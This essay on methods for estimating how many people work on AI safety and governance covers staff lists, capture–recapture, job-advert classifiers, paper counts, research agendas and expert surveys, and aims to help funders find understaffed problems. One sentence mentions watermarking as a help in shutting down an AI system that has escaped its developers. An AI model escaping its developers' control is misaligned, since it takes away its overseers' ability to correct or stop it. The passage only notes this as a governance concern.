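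The trend lines in the 2025 analysis suggest growth of about 30% a year, well below the 71% a year needed to grow fivefold in three years. But the analysis uses each organisation's present staff count for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind has 30 technical safety staff in every year from 2010. This inflates the totals for the early years and makes growth look slower than it was. One reader who had worked in the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then working on AI's existential risks, compared with about 50 in the analysis.

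Another reader pointed out that the 2022 analysis put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, while the 2025 analysis put it above 100. The reader suggested that if McAleese keeps finding people who have already worked in the field for years, there are probably more to find, and the true number in 2025 might be 50–100% higher than his estimate. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, but that some of the difference came from changes to his model.

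### Estimating how many organisations are missing

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many animals they failed to catch. They catch some fish from a lake, mark them and release them. If half of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of all the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning works for two lists of organisations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one list has 45 organisations, another has 60, and 30 are on both. The first list contains 30 of the 60 organisations on the second, or half. If it also contains half of all organisations, the total is 45 / 0.5 = 90. In general,

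estimated total = size of list A × size of list B ÷ number on both.

In the example, the estimated total is 45 × 60 / 30 = 90 organisations. The two lists together contain 75 different organisations, so about 15 are on neither. By the usual formula, the margin of error for the total is about 13 either way.

This only works if being on one list doesn't make an organisation more likely to be on the other. Lists of AI safety organisations often fail this condition because their compilers copy from each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), for example, collected papers from 35 labs and other individual authors, chosen using references in earlier work. That is a reasonable way to collect papers, but comparing such a list with its own sources would reveal little about what they all missed.

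Copying between lists makes the estimate too low. Suppose that 90 organisations exist and the first list has 45 of them, but whoever made the second list borrowed from the first, so that 40 of its 60 entries are on both. The estimate falls to 45 × 60 / 40, or about 68. The two lists together contain 65 organisations, so only about 3 seem to be missing when 25 are. The estimate is also too low when some organisations are much better known than others, because the well-known ones tend to be on both lists and the obscure ones on neither.

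Published totals can rely on the same source. In 2022, 80,000 Hours and an introduction to effective altruism both put the number of people working on AI safety at about 300, but both used the AI Watch database, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. A reader of McAleese's 2022 count complained that the database lacked several well-known researchers and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

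Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one list covers mainly American groups and the other mainly European ones, few groups will be on both, however complete each list is for its own region. Different spellings can also hide matches. McAleese's list has "AI Standards Labs" and "Centre for Governance of AI", while the AISafety.com map has "AI Standards Lab" and "Centre for the Governance of AI". Exact text matching would count these two organisations as four.

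The AISafety.com map allows a rough check of how complete McAleese's list was. In March 2026, the map had 24 entries whose only category was governance. Matching by hand found 13 of them (54%) among McAleese's original 45 organisations. The missing ones included RAND's programme on global risks, the Institute for Law & AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. If his list included the same share of all non-technical organisations, there would be about 83 of them.

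The check covered only 24 organisations, so the real figure could easily be anywhere from 60 to 130. Some of the 24 may also have been founded or become prominent after September 2025, which would make the estimate too high. But the best-known groups probably appear on both the map and McAleese's list, which would make it too low. The missing organisations may well be smaller on average too, so 83 organisations wouldn't necessarily mean 83/45 times as many people. Still, his list probably missed a substantial part of the field.

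### Counting job adverts

Capture–recapture misses people who work outside the kinds of organisation the two lists cover, such as the one AI policy specialist at a trade union. Job adverts can reveal such roles, because a researcher can search adverts from all employers. But they measure how many people employers want to hire rather than how many they already employ.

In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita of CSET show how to count people on a large scale. They looked for people who build AI systems, so their results don't cover governance, but their method could be adapted.

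The study started with 56,000 US job adverts. Some were drawn at random from all adverts and others from those mentioning AI or machine learning, because a purely random sample would have contained very few relevant jobs. Experts labelled 1,023 of them by hand, looking mainly at the job title and duties rather than the list of skills. An advert counted if the job clearly contributed to the technical development of AI, even if it required no technical AI skills, so some project managers' jobs did. If the contribution was doubtful, the advert counted only if the job required those skills.

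Labelling many thousands of adverts by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers wrote more than 60 rough rules, some based on keywords and others on questions put to a language model. One rule counted any advert with the phrase "build machine learning pipelines", and another excluded job titles like "attorney". Software compared how the rules agreed and disagreed, and gave each advert a provisional label. The researchers then trained a simple statistical classifier on 50,000 of these adverts and tested it on 108 others that they had labelled by hand.

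The classifier, which defines AI development jobs by what people do in them, found 43 of the 45 such jobs in the test and wrongly included 7 of the 63 others. It identified about 1.6 million (0.3%) of the 484.6 million US job adverts from January 2010 to February 2026 as AI development jobs. CSET's previous method, which relied on occupation alone, would have identified 80 million, 50 times as many.

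To estimate how many people already do this work, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita took the share of adverts in each occupation that were for AI development and multiplied it by the number of people employed in that occupation. Their estimate was about 519,000 people, compared with nearly 28 million under the old definition. The estimate is accurate only if AI jobs make up the same share of existing jobs as of advertised ones, which nobody has tested directly for AI roles. A fast-growing field probably makes up a larger share of adverts than of existing jobs, so the estimate may be too high.

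Someone adapting the method to AI governance would have to rewrite the rules, starting with the one that excludes attorneys. They would also have to separate work on catastrophic risks from corporate compliance, which has far more jobs and uses much of the same vocabulary.

The biggest difficulty would be that relevant jobs are rare. Suppose that one job advert in 10,000 is for a governance job, and that a classifier finds 95% of these but wrongly includes one in 1,000 of the rest. Out of a million adverts, it would find 95 of the 100 governance jobs and add about 1,000 false ones. More than 90% of its results would be wrong, even though it classifies 99.9% of adverts correctly.

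CSET's test can't rule out a milder version of this problem. In the test, 86% of the adverts the classifier picked out were correct, but 42% of the test adverts were for AI development, compared with well under 1% of adverts in general. The share that are correct among the 1.6 million could therefore be quite different.

The remedy is to check by hand a random sample of the adverts that the classifier picks out. Then

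estimated number of jobs = adverts picked out × share that are correct ÷ share of real jobs found.

In the invented example, that is 1,095 × 0.087 / 0.95, or about 100, which is the true number. The last term is the hardest to measure, because measuring it requires real governance adverts collected without the classifier's help. Adverts on the websites of known governance organisations would be easy to collect, but they would mostly test whether the classifier can find jobs people already know about.

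## Counting publications by topic

Researchers leave a public record when they publish, and sorting tens of thousands of papers with software takes far less effort than a headcount. A paper count has five steps: choosing which conferences, journals or websites to cover, collecting titles and abstracts, sorting the papers by topic, checking a sample by hand, and comparing each topic's share across years or institutions.

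The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset from 2026, covers three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It includes all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 to 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026, which hadn't taken place yet. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subtopics.

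The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total, as safety papers. The largest subtopic, with 657 papers, was interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Policy and governance had 26 papers, about three a year.

### Why 26 papers don't show a shortage

Far more people work on AI governance than a funder might infer from the figure of 26. McAleese counts roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, so if papers were proportional to staff, non-technical people would have written about 45% of the safety papers. The tracker's two non-technical subtopics, policy and governance plus strategy and forecasting, have 34 papers between them, or 1.5%. Applied to McAleese's 1,100 FTEs, that share would imply a non-technical field of 16 people instead of 500.

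The difference arises mainly because governance researchers mostly publish elsewhere. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) listed at least five policy papers on its website between November 2024 and January 2025, on topics such as the UK's planned frontier AI bill and insurance against emerging risks. At that rate, this one institute would produce as many governance papers in about a year as the three conferences accepted in eight years. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also publishes analysis on its website. Lawyers write for law reviews, and many policy staff write memos that only officials see.

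The three conferences accept 20–30% of submissions, and their reviewers look mainly for technical contributions. The count of 26 papers therefore depends much more on what the reviewers accept than on how many people work on the topic.

The tracker's categories lower the figure further because each paper gets only one label. A paper on auditing hiring software would probably go under ethics and fairness rather than the governance subtopic. A paper on a test that regulators could use to detect dangerous capabilities would go under capability evaluations.

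Some datasets leave out policy research almost by definition. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a classifier on articles labelled by CSET staff. Under the rules in ETO's *How we define AI safety*, public policy research is less likely to count, even if it discusses AI safety, because it generally aims to change developers' incentives rather than make systems safer directly. A shortage of policy papers in that dataset would not be evidence of a shortage in the field.

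The choice of venues can make other subjects look neglected too. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, three of them devoted to ethics and society. Those three published 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of the 254 that focused on race. A count limited to the other seven, which cover machine learning and language, would have missed more than half of the papers on race.

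### Comparing companies with universities

Researchers can also use paper counts to compare institutions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure et al., 2025) compares papers from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It defines governance research broadly, as technical and policy work on safety and reliability, so most of its sample is technical.

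"Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a free database of research papers, for terms such as "language model". OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic, so the study also included research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. This produced 9,439 papers on generative AI. Keeping only papers with keywords such as "safety", "bias" and "governance" removed about half, and a language model removed most of the rest, leaving 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The model then sorted these into eight categories.

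Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and his co-authors divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. This kept any paper from being counted more than once and reduced the 1,178 papers to the equivalent of 693.

Corporate research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models, mostly before release. The companies consistently gave policy and governance low priority. In a separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers, only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones covered high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. None of the papers on behavioural risks covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots.

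The universities published 2.3 papers for every corporate one overall, but the ratio was nearly six to one on medical uses and more than six to one on misinformation. Accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors, made up a larger share of corporate papers (about 1.6%) than of academic ones (0.8%), so the companies didn't neglect every problem that arises after release.

The categories exaggerate the gap somewhat. The alignment category includes several papers on persuasion and on models' tendency to flatter users, which makes the category for risks after release look smaller. The researchers also used two language models to re-examine the testing papers, and these classified 15–35% of them as dealing substantively with systems already in use.

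The bigger uncertainty is whether a topic with few papers also has few staff. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on content moderation and filtering, but AI companies run moderation systems that somebody has to build and maintain. Companies also have commercial and legal reasons not to publish what they learn about harm to users. Google DeepMind's output of public papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and the study cites a report that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. Its safety staff could have grown during the same period.

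*Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, an earlier count by the think tank IAPS, has the same limitation. It sorted 80 papers published by three companies between January 2022 and July 2024, and found none on two approaches that academics and civil society groups were exploring. But it cautioned that companies may have good reasons to withhold some research, such as keeping security details from adversaries.

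The study by Strauss and his co-authors is good evidence that outsiders can read little about what happens after companies release their models, so a funder could reasonably pay independent researchers to investigate it. The study is much weaker evidence that companies employ too few people on the problem.

Citation counts wouldn't solve this, because they measure influence, and one missing paper can change them a lot. For example, the dataset seems to lack an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, and all of OpenAI's other papers together had 17,709.

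### Definitions and relevance to severe risk

Two counts can disagree even about whether a field's share of papers is growing. According to the tracker, safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 6.1% in 2025. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that "responsible AI" papers had stayed at around 8% of the total at the same three conferences since 2019.

Stanford HAI's count and the tracker's can both be right because they cover different topics. Stanford HAI searched for keywords covering privacy, fairness and explainability as well as safety and security. The tracker's safety class is mostly about advanced AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or that people misuse. Work on those problems could grow quickly while the broader category grew only as fast as the conferences. The narrower definition is better for someone interested in catastrophic-risk governance.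 Only one of Stanford HAI's four subtopics mentions governance, and it covers privacy and data governance.

Broad definitions also produce much larger totals. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. It covers many more venues than the tracker, and its definition includes ordinary reliability problems. In ETO's *AI safety* data for 2019–2024, the ten companies with the most articles include IBM and the engineering firm Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

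The word "governance" is also imprecise. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) charts the number of "AI governance" papers by year, but it largely treats governance as making models secure and trustworthy. A funder looking for work on treaties or legislation would therefore learn little from the chart.

None of these datasets measures how much a paper would help prevent a catastrophe. The tracker's makers considered adding such a score but found that language models judged it poorly and people sometimes contradicted each other. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a database of nearly 4,000 papers, describes most of them as not substantive and written mainly to advance academic careers. That is one reader's opinion, but even if it is only partly right, a topic with hundreds of papers could still lack people doing useful work.

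### Converting papers into people

The 1/N rule needs a number of people, so a paper count has to go through one more calculation:

FTEs in an area = papers per year ÷ papers per FTE per year.

The number of papers a full-time researcher produces each year varies by topic. Suppose, with invented figures, that conferences and journals publish 60 papers a year on interpretability and 10 on AI liability. If a full-time interpretability researcher produces the equivalent of three papers a year and a lawyer working full-time on liability produces one every two years, each area has the equivalent of 20 full-time researchers. Someone who compared only the paper counts would conclude that interpretability had six times as many researchers as liability.

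Counting authors helps only a little in estimating how much work a topic gets. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of co-authorship, found 3.2 authors for every paper in its dataset, but a byline doesn't show whether an author spent a week or a year on the paper.

Paper counts can also change much faster than staff numbers. Stanford HAI counted 788 responsible AI papers from the United States and 322 from China in 2024, then 394 and 812 in 2025. Half of the American researchers are very unlikely to have left the field in a year. The counts more plausibly shifted because of changes in what people submitted, what the conferences accepted or how the index assigned papers to countries.

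Papers also appear long after the work begins. A team that started in mid-2026 may publish nothing until 2027, and a study of the literature adds another delay. The peer-reviewed version of the comparison between companies and universities, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), covers papers only up to March 2025. The preprint found a notable absence of corporate research on the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Anyone who wants to fund such work should check whether that is still true.

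### When a paper count is informative

A low count is stronger evidence that a problem is understaffed when most people working on it normally publish in the places searched. This is often true of technical governance, which develops the tools that rules depend on, such as tests of AI systems and ways to verify developers' claims.

In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) looked for research that tests AI systems on foreign policy tasks, such as responding to a crisis. They combined papers from machine-learning conferences with a collection on AI governance and another on subjects close to foreign policy. They screened 79,954 records for keywords, used language models to assess the best 1,370 candidates and reviewed the results themselves. Only 12 papers qualified. Five tested systems on realistic problems, and the other seven used substitutes such as the board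 game Diplomacy.

To see what the keywords had missed, they examined 500 of the excluded records and found no relevant papers. When a random sample of n records contains no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is 0.6%. Roughly 78,600 records were excluded, so there could be up to about 470 relevant papers among them. The real number is probably far smaller, because it is hard to write an abstract about foreign policy without using any of the obvious words. But finding papers this rare requires a larger sample, preferably one drawn from the excluded papers most likely to be relevant.

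The result is still much better evidence of a gap than the tracker's 26 papers, because people who design public tests of AI systems usually publish them. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that it doesn't cover tests that governments run in secret. The tracker leaves out workshops, including the one on technical AI governance held alongside ICML 2026 where their own paper appeared.

Trends at a single conference are also more informative than levels, because if reviewers' tastes stay roughly the same, a topic's rise or fall probably reflects what people are working on. A topic's share of papers shows how much attention it gets compared with other topics, but the number of papers is closer to what the 1/N rule requires. At the tracker's three conferences, safety's share rose about 25-fold between 2019 and 2026. The number of safety papers rose even more, from 9 to 999, because the conferences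 also grew.

Papers can also reveal people whom a list of organisations would miss. The tracker's makers searched the 2026 safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found them in only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text they could retrieve. They estimate that they missed around 10% of the links to organisations, far too few to explain why they found no links in the other 804 papers. Much of the technical work now seems to come from people outside the organisations that a headcount like McAleese's covers.

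### Building a better collection for governance

A collection meant to reveal gaps in governance should cover the places where governance specialists publish, including think-tank websites, law reviews, standards documents, legislative testimony, responses to public consultations, and ethics conferences and workshops. It should also cover several languages. ETO's figures, for instance, leave out articles published only in Chinese.

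Following citations is a poor way to find governance publications. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and used a language model to select those that were clearly about safety. It acknowledges that this method favours papers similar to the first 350 and misses many blog posts. The method would also miss many policy reports, which, like blog posts, often aren't in citation databases.

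Surveys of AI governance writing each cover only part of it. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) analyses keywords in academic publications and relates the research to the Act's risk categories. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) uses a topic model to group EU policy documents with similar content. A funder would need both kinds of source, because a topic with few academic articles may have plenty of official guidance.

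Anyone counting publications should treat a report, its preprint and the later journal article as one piece of work, and record what kind of document each item is. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* notes that a simple count of its own data gives a narrow document the same weight as a major executive action. Recording authors' names and employers lets the person counting estimate how many people produced the documents.

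The categories should include one for documents that fit nowhere else. *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025), which sorted 20 years of engineering abstracts, put 9.8% of them in an "Other" category and treated it as a sign that the list of topics might need revising. In AI governance, a new problem would probably show up in the "Other" category first.

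Even a careful collection of publications will favour problems that are easy to write about. Arb Research tried to include early-stage work in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), but acknowledges that it mostly found work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. In governance, this bias means a count will capture more of the work on analysing bills than of the work on persuading committees to pass them.

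## Using research agendas and lists of open problems

Researchers often publish lists of open problems, which are questions they consider unanswered and worth working on. These lists are an obvious place to look for understaffed problems, but many open problems already have plenty of people working on them. For instance, Barnard and Robertson's *AI governance and strategy* suggests investigating why almost all economists doubt that AI will cause explosive economic growth, and describes the question as extremely valuable but "quite crowded".

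A problem can also have a known solution but nobody to carry it out. Casper and Mindermann (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A list of open questions would leave out the work of creating those incentives, even if few people are doing it.

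### What the main lists contain

Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda is now mainly of historical interest. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) describes it as concentrating on social and political problems, such as job losses, inequality, shifts in national power and races between AI developers. The 2024 paper itself catalogues technical work that supports governance. For example, a race that leads developers to neglect safety may create a need for technical security measures.

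The catalogue, which has 33 authors, sorts 101 example questions by six "capacities", such as assessing AI systems and verifying claims about them, and by four "targets": data, computing hardware, models and deployment. One question under verification and computing hardware is how to verify the location of an AI chip. The catalogue leaves out non-technical research, though Reuel and colleagues warn that many governance problems may need mainly non-technical solutions.

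Maas's 2023 review, *Advanced AI Governance*, shows gaps indirectly, by naming some topics without citing any sources. For these topics, Maas either found little work or missed the work that exists. Of the ten possible routes to advanced AI in the review, only the merging of human and digital cognition has no source. That may be a real gap in the literature, but researchers may also have ignored this route because they think it is unlikely to succeed.

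Barnard and Robertson wrote their list shortly after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It covers ten topics, from corporate governance to China, and most come with a short summary of past work, which makes it easier to see what people have already tried. They drew on other people's lists but favoured the questions Barnard thought most useful, and neither of them had held a job in AI governance research or implementation.

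The longest list is in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. It groups about 400 questions under scenarios such as an international halt to advanced AI development and a US government project to build advanced AI first. It also labels the questions best suited to people inside the US government or AI companies. These labels help outside researchers rule out questions they can do little about, such as those on diplomatic back-channels between rival governments, even if nobody else is working on them.

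Barnett and Scher also star the questions they consider especially important, which together with their sub-questions make up about 40% of the list. Funders who adopt a list's priorities also adopt the assumptions behind them. These stars, for example, depend heavily on Barnett and Scher's view that a halt is the most credible way to avoid human extinction. Barnard doubts that international agreements on AI will matter much, so he would presumably star fewer questions about enforcing one.

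The Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026, depends less on any one person's views. It combines the International AI Safety Report with other recent attempts to set research priorities. The draft went to a steering committee and to everyone at a conference in Singapore, and was then revised several times to reflect points of broad agreement. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. This process removes eccentric priorities, but it may also remove questions whose importance only a few people have noticed, and those are especially likely to be understaffed. The report also excludes AI policy research, so if a policy question is missing from it, that isn't evidence either way.

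### Comparing policy documents with current techniques

In June 2024, a month before the catalogue appeared, some of the same researchers published a position paper, *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024). It looked for gaps more systematically, by comparing what governments ask for with what current techniques can do.

They started with five documents. These were the EU AI Act, two American documents (the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and Biden's Executive Order 14110), and two sets of Chinese rules, one on algorithms that recommend content and one on deepfakes and other AI-generated material. From each, they picked out passages that rely on technology, sorted them into data, computing power, models and output, and checked the research literature to see whether the necessary techniques existed. Some of their findings were:

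| What governments ask for | Where | State of the techniques in mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Less bias in training data | EU | No generally accepted way to put fairness into technical terms |
| Protection of personal data | US, China | Attackers could make language models reveal personal information |
| Control over how AI uses one's data | US | Developers often kept training data secret, and outsiders had few ways to discover what it contained |
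| Reports of large training runs | EU, US | Developers could report them, but nobody could verify whether a large model was being trained |
| Tests for serious risks | EU, US | For many risks, no tests existed |
| Ways to label and detect AI-generated content | US | Watermarks had improved, but unmarked content was hard to detect |

More researchers would help with only some of these gaps. They could look for ways to stop language models from leaking personal information, or develop tests for risks that have none. But hiring engineers won't settle disagreements about what fairness means. A law requiring developers to disclose their training data might do more for people's control over their data than another research team would. Honest companies can already report their training runs, so the gap there is in enforcement. One proposal for enforcing reporting is to make chips that record or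 limit how many computations they perform.

This method starts from something a government has already asked for, so somebody is likely to use the answer. That is less certain with a list based on researchers' interests.

But the method identifies missing techniques, and a technique can be missing because the problem is hard, even if many people are working on it. Reuel and colleagues describe the topics they suggest as illustrations and don't rank them. They also acknowledge that research already exists on most of these topics. Fairness and privacy, for example, are well-established research subjects.

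The results also depend on which documents one reads and when. The position paper left out China's interim rules on generative AI for lack of space. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, so several American entries in the table no longer rest on a federal order. The gap in verifying training runs remains, because the EU AI Act still requires developers to notify the European Commission when the computing power used to train a model passes a threshold. Anyone repeating the comparison should first check which documents are still in force.

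Citing a 2017 source, the paper also reports that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States took government jobs, while over 65% went to the private sector and more than 25% stayed in academia. These figures don't show how many experts governments need, and the paper says there is little empirical evidence on how well prepared governments are.

Its best example of why such a shortage would matter comes from aviation. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration didn't fully understand the software later implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. The software was wrongly classified as low-risk and escaped closer scrutiny. An AI regulator could make the same mistake even if every test it needed already existed.

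### From a list to a candidate gap

Question 65 in the catalogue by Reuel and colleagues can serve as an example of how to get from a list to a candidate gap. The question is how to make watermarks on AI output robust to deliberate removal. A watermark here is a signal in a text, image or recording that people can't perceive but a program can detect.

The first step in using an agenda or list is to copy every question into a spreadsheet, with its source, date and any labels. A separate column should mark entries that are tasks rather than research questions. For example, one entry in Barnett and Scher's list says that AI developers should implement good security for their algorithmic secrets. That work requires security engineers, and a year of research on it might change nothing.

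Two questions should be merged if the same people could work on both and an answer to one would largely answer the other. Question 67 in the catalogue, on how robust detectors of AI-generated content can be as AI improves, sounds similar to question 65, on watermarking. They should stay separate because watermarking needs the cooperation of whoever runs the AI model, whereas a detector has to work without it.

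Lists sometimes name the same technique for different purposes. The catalogue covers verifying a chip's location partly to enforce export controls, while Barnett and Scher suggest location tracking as one way to check that a country has declared all its data centres. Enforcing export controls requires knowing where a particular chip is, whereas checking a declaration requires knowing that no chips are missing from it. The shared engineering can go in one row, but the remaining work for each use needs its own row.

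**Mentions of a problem count for more when they are independent.** Watermarking appears in the position paper, the catalogue, Barnett and Scher's agenda and the Singapore Consensus, but these four mentions are worth little more than one. Three of the position paper's four authors also worked on the catalogue, and six of the catalogue's 33 authors contributed to the Singapore Consensus, including Stephen Casper, one of its lead writers. Barnett and Scher name the catalogue as one of the two works most similar to their own, and they mention watermarking only as a possible help in shutting down an AI system that has escaped its developers.

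Sources outside the lists give better evidence that the question matters. Article 50 of the EU AI Act contains requirements on detecting AI-generated media that, according to the catalogue, were impossible to meet with the tools available when the catalogue was published.

Two independent mentions of a problem can be stronger evidence than four that aren't independent. Barnard thinks that human capital, the skilled people AI development depends on, is an underexplored lever for governing AI. Barnett and Scher, whose list has no authors in common with Barnard's, also call for more work on levers other than chips and security, mainly steering leading researchers away from dangerous projects. Both lists describe the subject as neglected, which is more useful than calling it open. Repeated mentions are evidence that a question is important, but they don't show that few people are working on it.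 A question on every list has probably attracted more researchers than a question on only one.

**Places to search for later work** include papers that cite the list, newer lists, and recent laws and technical standards. In 2024, the catalogue reported that watermarks worked better in images and audio than in text, and that some were easy to fake. It also cited a 2023 paper by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, who argued that under certain assumptions it is impossible to make a strong watermark, meaning one that an attacker can't remove without noticeably spoiling the content. If they are right, no number of researchers can completely solve question 65.

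Two years later, people could still remove watermarks by tampering with the content. But Casper and Mindermann compare watermarks to fingerprints, which are useful to the police even though criminals can avoid leaving them. They think the largest barrier is standardising the methods and getting them into applications. They cite no data for this, but many specialists had a chance to correct their judgement about the state of the field.

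**Who works on it now?** The Singapore Consensus cites papers on watermarking and detection from 2024 and 2025, so researchers were still publishing on both then. The catalogue names the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops standards for certifying where digital content came from, and the Content Authenticity Initiative, which does similar work. A full count would add the engineers who build watermarking into products at AI and social media companies, and the officials responsible for enforcing Article 50. Neither list gives staff numbers for any of these groups, so the next step is to count the people in each.

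Question 65 is therefore still open, but it is a weak candidate for an understaffed problem. Agreeing on a common standard and getting companies to use it is a better candidate. We still don't know whether that work is understaffed, but a funder who relied on the catalogue alone would probably have funded another watermarking algorithm.

### Why lists favour some problems

People tend to list the problems they already study. When asked which areas of research were most neglected, Seth Baum, who researches catastrophic risks, named five in AI, including corporate governance and the implications of military AI for catastrophic risk. He acknowledged that his answers closely matched his own research agenda, which might be a source of bias, but added that he tries to study the most important open questions. An unbiased researcher's answers would probably match their agenda too, so the match doesn't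 discredit the list, but someone without a stake in the answer should check it.

The same pattern appears in a comment on Barnard and Robertson's list. A reader wrote that the effect on international AI governance of AUKUS, a security pact between Australia, the UK and the US, was not well covered. The same reader was preparing a longer post on the subject.

Authors' expertise also affects how much detail each topic gets. Barnett and Scher spend about four pages on controlling AI through computer chips but give only four bullet points to the institutions that would enforce a pause in AI development. They explain that there are many important questions about institutions, but that these fall outside their expertise. Someone who counted the questions under each heading would wrongly conclude that chips had far more unsolved problems than institutions.

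Lists also favour research questions over tasks that someone has to carry out. The catalogue has 24 questions about verification but only 3 about turning governance goals into concrete requirements, technical standards and procedures. Yet Reuel and colleagues write that many governance efforts still lack effective requirements and standards. Barnett and Scher consider support from key decision-makers the hardest thing to obtain in building the world's capacity for a halt. Research can help win that support, but someone also has to meet the decision-makers.

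One remedy is to ask what would have to happen after someone answered each question. For example, if engineers found a reliable way to locate chips, chipmakers would have to build it in, governments would have to require it, and officials would have to investigate chips that turned up in the wrong place. Each of these tasks should go into the spreadsheet, because any of them could have fewer people working on it than the research does.

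Some questions on these lists go out of date faster than others. Barnard and Robertson asked how the EU's new AI Board would function and who was likely to be appointed to it. Those questions expire once the board starts work, but their question about why the Montreal Protocol succeeded in protecting the ozone layer could stay useful for decades. Priorities also change. The second Singapore Consensus, a year after the first, gave society's resilience to AI incidents its own section because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

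A popular list can also make its own claims of neglect untrue. Suppose two people work on a question when a well-known list recommends it, and ten readers independently join them. Under the 1/N rule, one more person would then add only a sixth as much as before the list came out. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but these lists are meant to attract people. The catalogue has a table that directs cryptographers, hardware engineers and others to the sections that suit them, so readers with the same training may well choose the same questions.

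A published list can't show who has started working on its questions since it came out. Its authors may know, because people sometimes write to them before starting. Barnett and Scher expect to work on only a small part of their list and invite other researchers to contact them about coordinating. Before funding or starting a project, it is worth emailing a list's authors to ask who else has contacted them about the same question.

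## Surveying experts about where effort should go

A research agenda may reflect the views of only two authors. In a priority survey, dozens or hundreds of people say where extra money or staff would do the most good. Their opinions are close to what a funder wants to know, but they don't show how many people already work in each area, and few respondents will have counted.

Respondents who say "more people should work on this" may also have different reasons: they may think that the problem is very important, that progress would be easy, or that hardly anyone is working on it. In a February 2026 survey of people who work on catastrophic risks, one respondent considered every area on the list extremely important, so they answered mainly based on which areas seemed most neglected. Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with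 it. Both answers depend on beliefs about who is already working on the problem, and readers can't tell from the averages whether those beliefs are right.

### Design choices

The people who know an area best usually work in it, so they have a stake in where effort goes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks and asked them to estimate severity only for the risks they knew about. This avoided uninformed guesses, but meant that a different group of 34 to 163 people judged each risk. One risk could therefore score higher than another because its group was more worried in general. Some experts had also nominated themselves, which may have attracted people who were unusually concerned about AI.

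Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see everyone's answers and anonymous reasons, and may then revise their own. After three rounds, the risks with the highest expected severity included dangerous AI capabilities, races between developers, and power centralisation. The researchers point out that they didn't ask how easy each risk would be to reduce. In the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, their results are evidence about importance only.

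A survey's designer must also choose between a fixed list of options and open-ended answers. A fixed list makes answers easy to compare, but it leaves out whatever the designer didn't think of. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) offered respondents 105 areas of technical research, and they suggested 16 more.

Experts' free written answers and their ratings can also seem to disagree. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Delphi study of European AI governance, several experts stressed citizen participation in their written answers, but it came last in the ratings. This may be because, as one expert commented, participation matters, but creating procedures that can make use of it matters even more. It is sensible to ask for written answers before showing experts the list of items to rate, so that the list doesn't influence those answers.

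A disadvantage of ratings is that respondents can score almost everything highly. In the Delphi study, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. A funder who can afford to work on only two risks needs answers that distinguish more sharply between the risks.

Ranking forces respondents to choose, as in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, where 72% of national security professionals put misuse by adversaries among their top three threats. But a top-three question doesn't record anything below third place, so if every respondent ranked drafting legislation fourth, it would get no votes, just like an area they all considered worthless.

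Finally, respondents need to know where the extra people would come from. Someone might welcome ten new recruits to a well-staffed area but object to moving ten people there from a smaller one. If the question doesn't specify, some respondents will assume new recruits and others will assume transfers.

### The 2026 Summit survey

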